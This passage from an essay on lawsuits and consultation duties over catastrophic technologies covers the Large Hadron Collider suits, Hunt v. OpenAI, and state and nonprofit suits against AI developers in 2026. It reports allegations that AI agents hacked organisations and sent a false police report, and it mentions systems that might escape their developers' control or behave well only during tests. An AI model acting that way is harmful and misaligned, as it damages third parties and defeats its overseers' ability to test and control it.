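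The strongest duty to consult is in the Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty that binds the European Union and most European countries. It requires officials to let the public take part in decisions on whether to permit certain projects, such as nuclear power stations and large chemical plants, while all options are still open. Officials must then take due account of what people said. A later amendment extends public participation to decisions about deliberately releasing genetically modified organisms.

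The convention does not list training an AI model among these projects. A large data centre might need public consultation because of its power plant, but that consultation would cover smoke and noise rather than what the computers might do. The amendment on organisms covers deliberate releases, but the mirror-life scientists also worry about accidental escapes. The convention does not give the public a veto, and the United States is not a party to it.

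Of these laws, only environmental review laws require anyone to consult the public before an irreversible step, and they mostly apply to projects that need government permission or money. Under SB 53, a California company about to train a far more capable model must publish how it manages catastrophic risk, but neither SB 53 nor negligence law requires it to ask the people at risk whether it should go ahead.

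## Lawsuits to stop a feared catastrophe

People who fear a catastrophe can sue even if nobody has to consult them. Damages would be useless after an extinction, so they have to ask a judge beforehand for an injunction, a court order forbidding the activity. American federal judges dismissed suits over a particle collider and against OpenAI without deciding whether either was dangerous. In 2026, state officials and advocacy groups brought new suits against AI companies in state courts.

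### Who may sue

A federal court will hear a case only if the person suing has standing, meaning a concrete personal injury that the court can remedy. If a factory poisons a woman's well, she has standing, but a man in another state who is furious about it does not, even if his anger is justified.

In the Ninth Circuit's *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), an appeal about the Large Hadron Collider, the judges listed what a plaintiff must show: an injury, a causal link between the injury and the defendant's conduct, and a likelihood that winning would remedy the injury. Someone who wants an injunction has usually not been hurt yet, so the injury may lie in the future. But the Supreme Court has said a future injury must be "certainly impending", a phrase the judge quoted in the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025). The injury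 must also affect the plaintiff personally, which excludes people whose objections are only moral or political.

A risk of extinction fits these rules badly because nobody can show that the disaster is certain, and because it threatens everyone in much the same way.

### The collider case

On 21 March 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued in Hawaii to stop the collider. Cuniberti (2008), in *Jurisdiction to Prevent the End of the World*, describes Sancho as a Spanish science writer and Wagner as a retired American radiation safety officer. They feared strangelets, black holes and a runaway reaction set off by a magnetic monopole, a hypothetical particle with only one magnetic pole.

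They sued CERN and the American agencies that had helped to pay for the machine. Their main argument was that the agencies should first have studied its environmental effects under the National Environmental Policy Act. But that act covers only "major Federal actions", so in the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), Judge Helen Gillmor considered how much of the project was American. The United States had contributed $531 million of an estimated $5.84 billion:

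531,000,000 ÷ 5,840,000,000 ≈ 0.09, or 9%.

Earlier courts had found that 10% of a project's cost was too little to count. The Americans had agreed to help build only 38 of about 1,890 magnets and could attend CERN council meetings but not vote. Gillmor dismissed the case on 26 September 2008 without deciding whether the plaintiffs had standing or whether the collider was safe.

Her test makes sense for an ordinary bridge or dam, because an agency can't do much about a project it doesn't control. But the test doesn't depend on how dangerous the project is. If the same $531 million had paid for most of a $600 million collider, the agencies would have found it much harder to avoid a study, even if the smaller machine were safer.

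Gillmor also wrote that Congress had not passed the act to bring this debate into federal court. She quoted the Supreme Court's view that policy disagreements belong in the political process. But by her own account, the American government had no vote at CERN and had already delivered its contribution to construction. American voters therefore could have done very little about the collider through politics either.

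Wagner appealed. On 24 August 2010 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Hawaii, ruled that he lacked standing to sue. He had to show a "credible threat of harm", but the judges thought he had shown at most that the experiments had "potential adverse consequences". They added that if the Earth were destroyed, the lack of an American environmental study would not be the cause. A court order would not have helped him either, because CERN controlled the collider and he had never properly served it with the lawsuit.

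The last two points are hard to dispute, since Wagner had sued the wrong people. The first is less convincing, because whether a threat is credible depends on the physics, and the judges dismissed the fear as speculative without discussing the physics. Their ruling was also unpublished and set no precedent. It came 29 months after the original complaint, when the collider was already running, which would have been too late if the fear had been justified.

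Opponents also complained to the European Court of Human Rights. A reader who commented on Cuniberti's article quoted a news report that the court had refused an emergency injunction but let the case continue. The reader also pointed out that applicants must generally show that a breach of their rights directly affects them, and must go to their national courts first. Those rules work when a victim can still complain afterwards, but in this case only the emergency injunction could have prevented the feared harm.

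### How a judge could assess an expert's assurance

Judges are understandably reluctant to choose between physicists. In *The Black Hole Case*, law professor Eric Johnson thinks judges can review such a danger without mastering the science, by examining how the experts concluded that the work is safe. Judges can ask whether the underlying theory is well settled, how likely the experts' analysis is to contain mistakes, and whether the experts' interests or loyalties might have influenced them.

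A judge who did this for the collider in 2008 would have found some reasons for concern. Four of the safety review's five authors worked at CERN, and physicists had already had to replace an earlier argument about black holes. But the judge would also have found several published arguments that outsiders could check. It might have been reasonable to order an independent review, but not to shut down the collider.

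Johnson's approach is limited because a biased expert can still be right. His approach can help a judge decide how far to trust a safety report, but it doesn't provide a probability of disaster. If a judge treated every flaw in an assurance as proof of danger, almost any new experiment could be blocked.

### Two federal cases against OpenAI

The first lawsuits over AI combined many complaints. In May 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed *Cousart v. OpenAI*, a suit about AI's risks to humanity that included general grievances about policy. In a passage quoted in the Hunt order, the judge accepted that AI might raise "grave concerns for society" but told the plaintiffs that they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting".

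In 1976, the people of Cambridge could attend a public hearing before a city council that had the power to refuse Harvard's laboratory. No similar body could refuse OpenAI permission to train a model, which helps explain why people with political complaints kept bringing them to judges.

Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer in Hawaii, writes in Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* that he spent two years working with state legislators on AI safety bills, which died soon after they were introduced. In May 2025 he sued OpenAI, representing himself. He asked the court to keep the company's products out of Hawaii until it had adequate safety measures. For instance, he wanted OpenAI to restore its promise to spend 20% of its computing resources on safety research.

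Three of his five claims treated ChatGPT as a faulty product. He said its design was defective, that OpenAI had designed it negligently, and that the company had failed to warn people about the risks. He also claimed public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as the use of a road. His fifth claim relied on Hawaii's public trust doctrine, which requires the state to protect natural resources for its people.

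The judge dismissed the complaint on 17 September 2025 because Hunt lacked standing. Hunt had written that AI "could" disrupt professional jobs, that it "may" misrepresent Hawaiian culture, and that it had the "potential" to make inequality worse. The judge italicized such words and found the harms too speculative. This seems a little harsh, because an honest person writing about the future will often say "could". But many of the harms were also vague, and the judge found them too general to be concrete.

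Hunt also had not shown that they would affect him differently from anyone else in Hawaii. He argued that his expertise in AI safety set him apart, but the judge answered that knowing a lot about a danger does not give someone a personal stake in it. Hunt had described warnings from AI experts and OpenAI's own leaders. The judge's discussion of injury focused on harms to jobs, tourism, culture and the like, and did not address whether a risk of extinction might be different.

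The judge also agreed with OpenAI that an order against one company would not solve the problem, because others with similar systems could still operate in Hawaii. This resembles the developers' argument that if one of them stops, another will go ahead. An awkward consequence of this reasoning is that the more companies do something dangerous, the harder it becomes to sue any one of them. Even so, Hunt's request was a poor way to prevent extinction, because OpenAI could have withdrawn ChatGPT from Hawaii and continued building stronger models in California, and a catastrophe that began there would have reached Honolulu.

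Hunt pointed out that in 2007 the Supreme Court had let Massachusetts challenge the federal government over greenhouse gases, although new rules might reduce global warming only slightly. The judge replied that Congress had specifically authorised that kind of challenge, but no statute gave Hunt a similar right.

The judge permanently dismissed the public trust claim because that doctrine binds the state, not private companies, but allowed Hunt to rewrite the other four claims. Hunt filed an amended complaint and again asked for an order against OpenAI. On 9 October a judge told the company to respond, according to Mealey's *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025).

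OpenAI had also argued that regulating AI is a political question for Congress and the president. Hunt replied that neither had done anything. The judge did not decide whether it was a political question.

### Florida and eight other states

Unlike Hunt, a state attorney general does not have to show a personal injury. The Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI in June 2026 under a power to enforce consumer protection law in the public interest. According to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*, the suit followed a review of conversations between ChatGPT and the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025. Florida accused OpenAI of hiding serious risks and misleading people about ChatGPT's safety.

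In September the attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked the court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent safeguards and approval. He also asked for several narrower orders, including one to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida.

In his 39-page motion, Uthmeier used OpenAI's own warnings against the company. "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast," the motion reads, referring to Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him up so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Uthmeier wrote that he was answering OpenAI's "cry for help".

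A company that asks for new rules has not admitted to breaking the existing ones. The warnings show that OpenAI could foresee serious harm, but Florida still has to prove that the company deceived people or broke the law in some other way, and that stopping all unapproved development is a suitable remedy. If Florida proves only that ChatGPT helped a gunman, a judge may instead order changes to how ChatGPT responds to violent users.

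Using these warnings in court could also discourage companies from giving them. If an executive's honest statement about danger becomes evidence against the company, its lawyers will want the next one to be vaguer, and the public will learn less. Florida's allegation that OpenAI concealed risks partly counteracts this, because companies can also be liable for hiding a danger.

OpenAI's Drew Pusateri replied that the company had already paused training its most capable models and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. He said OpenAI would work with Florida on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

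On 14 October eight more states sued OpenAI in their own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Most of their allegations concern harm they say has already happened, such as dangerous medical advice and encouragement to commit suicide. But the states also complain about AI agents that hacked other companies. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) quotes Idaho's claim that OpenAI's recklessness has created "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse".

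The states rely on consumer protection laws, and Geo.tv's *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that they also allege public nuisance. They want changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties, damages, and the profits OpenAI made from young users who were harmed. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they also want to restrict OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can show that the models are aligned with human values.

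A judge would have trouble enforcing that last demand. Researchers have no agreed test for whether a model shares human values, and a capable model might behave well only during tests. An order requiring conclusive proof would amount to a ban, while one that accepted the company's own tests might change very little.

OpenAI answered that it had built protections for children and would keep improving them. It said it was reviewing "misaligned models" and had found nothing close to the July attack on Hugging Face. It also repeated its request for industry-wide rules.

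These suits are more likely to change something than Hunt's was. Fortune reports that in August Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state that included stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram. But that settlement concerned harm to identifiable users. The states could win similar protections from OpenAI and, in exchange, drop the demand about self-improving models.

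### The suit against five developers

On 12 November 2026 four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a California state court in San Francisco. The groups are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with the July attack on Hugging Face. It then alleges that AI agents tried to hack a university library in New Mexico, got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

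The groups then quote the defendants. Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%, and Elon Musk has said it could cause "civilization destruction". Two days before the suit, Anthropic had told investors that an AI catastrophe might be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover. That possibility is also a problem for Gabriel Weil's proposal to require developers to insure against the disasters they risk causing.

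Some of the quotations are weaker evidence than they seem. The complaint quotes Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world", but Hunt, who also quoted it, thought Altman was probably joking. And a future can go really badly without everyone dying.

California's Unfair Competition Law lets people challenge unlawful business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five that the groups call unlawful:

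- letting AI systems improve themselves;
- developing human-level AI or superintelligence;
- releasing advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
- releasing systems that hack other people's computers;
- releasing systems that can escape their developers' control.

The hacking claim is probably the easiest to support, since breaking into computers is already illegal, though the groups would still have to show that the company is responsible for what its agent did. It is much harder to find an existing law against developing human-level AI, so for that claim the groups rely more on public nuisance law. Common Dreams quotes their lawyer, Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, as saying that the companies cause a public nuisance by knowingly building systems that pose a catastrophic risk. But nuisance law usually deals with something that is already interfering with people's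 lives, such as smoke or a blocked road.

Boston 25 News reports that the groups want the judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. In the press release reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, they describe a narrower freeze on increasingly advanced models that can escape human control. The broader version might also stop a company from releasing a small, specialised medical model.

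Phil Aroneanu, who runs the Irreplaceable Education Fund, says in the same press release that the freeze should last until AI is under control and "the American people have a say". A court could allow time for a public decision, but it would not make that decision. His wording also leaves out everyone who is not American.

Meta declined to comment and the other companies did not immediately respond. As of 13 November, no defendant had filed an answer and no court had ruled, according to Bot Mutiny.

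Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that the companies also face a suit with the opposite aim, in which AI users in Florida and California accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of illegally agreeing to slow down together. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. A court order or statute could avoid this problem, because companies that obeyed it would not need a deal with one another.

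### Can a threat to everyone injure anyone?

The federal cases seem to imply that no one has a right to sue over a danger that everyone shares. That would be a strange conclusion about extinction. An airline whose bad maintenance causes a crash cannot defend itself by saying that it injured all the passengers equally, because each passenger's death is a personal injury no matter how many others die.

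The larger obstacle is that plaintiffs must show a future injury is nearly certain. Suppose Amodei's 25% were the true chance that AI kills everyone. That would be two billion expected deaths, but a judge could still say that the injury was not "certainly impending". A homeowner certain to lose a $500 fence would meet that part of the test. The standing rule for future injuries, as the Hunt judge applied it, depends almost entirely on probability, whereas Learned Hand's formula for negligence also takes the size of the loss into account.

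The Ninth Circuit's phrase "credible threat" would be a better standard for such cases. A one-in-four chance of death would meet it, even though death is not certain. Judges could still reject a fear with no plausible mechanism behind it, but they would have to look at the evidence first.

There is still a good reason to keep some barrier, because if anyone on Earth could sue over any risk to humanity, opponents of a harmless experiment could keep trying different courts. If 100 judges each had an independent 1% chance of wrongly stopping it, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one would. The most pessimistic judge would decide for everyone, as with a veto over messages to space. Appeals would correct some of the mistakes, but an experiment can lose its funding or miss its season during an appeal.

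Standing is somewhat easier to establish in state courts, because the federal Constitution's limits on it do not apply there. The judge in Hunt's case noted that federal rules were stricter than Hawaii's. In California, however, private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property. That is probably why the four groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. If the argument succeeds again, lost staff time will give the groups standing in a case about their fear that AI could kill everyone.

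The law already has a way to deal with harm to the whole public. Under the traditional rule for public nuisance, the attorney general can sue on everyone's behalf, while a driver can sue over a blocked road only if hurt by the obstruction, not merely delayed. But an attorney general chooses which cases to bring and answers only to the voters of one state. Seven of the eight states that sued OpenAI in October have Republican attorneys general, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). That does not make their claims wrong, but a company might reasonably ask whether politics influenced the choice of target.

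The developers' admissions have changed the evidence more than the law. Wagner feared a machine that its builders had called safe in a published report, whereas the plaintiffs of 2026 fear systems that the builders themselves say might be catastrophic. Some of those systems have already broken into other people's computers. It would be hard to call the plaintiffs' fear mere speculation, but a chief executive's estimate still doesn't show when the harm will happen or which law the company is breaking.

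Suing five companies at once also reduces the problem that defeated Hunt, because an order would cover several of the leading rivals. The order would not cover developers in China, so the companies could still argue that someone else would go ahead.

### Are judges the right people to decide?

Judges have some advantages over company boards and legislatures. They usually have no stake in the product, they have to give reasons, and they must decide the cases properly before them even when politicians would prefer to wait. They can also order companies to hand over internal documents and executives to testify under oath. The public could learn much more about a developer's safety evidence this way than from a press release or a share prospectus.

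A trial judge in San Francisco or in Highlands County, Florida, is poorly placed to decide whether the world should have superhuman AI. The judge hears from the parties and perhaps a few outside experts. Nobody in the courtroom speaks for a patient in Nigeria who might want the medicines AI could help create, or for a farmer in Peru whom it might kill. A judge also cannot negotiate a treaty with China. A court that permanently froze AI would be deciding for eight billion people without asking them, much as the companies do now. A temporary freeze is easier to defend, since a higher court or a legislature could undo it.

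Courts are better suited to enforcing a procedure than to judging whether a model is safe. A judge can check whether a company published its safety case, let independent experts examine it and answered their objections before training began. Florida's request for independent approval comes close to this, though someone would have to choose the reviewers and decide what they should require.

Suing would be easier if a legislature gave people a right to such a procedure, as Congress did for challenges over greenhouse gases. Boston 25 News reports that Democrats who won control of Congress in November 2026 have stressed the need to regulate AI. A federal law might not be enough, because the Ninth Circuit told Wagner that even someone denied a required procedure must show a credible threat of harm. A state legislature could avoid that requirement by letting residents enforce the procedure in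 state courts.
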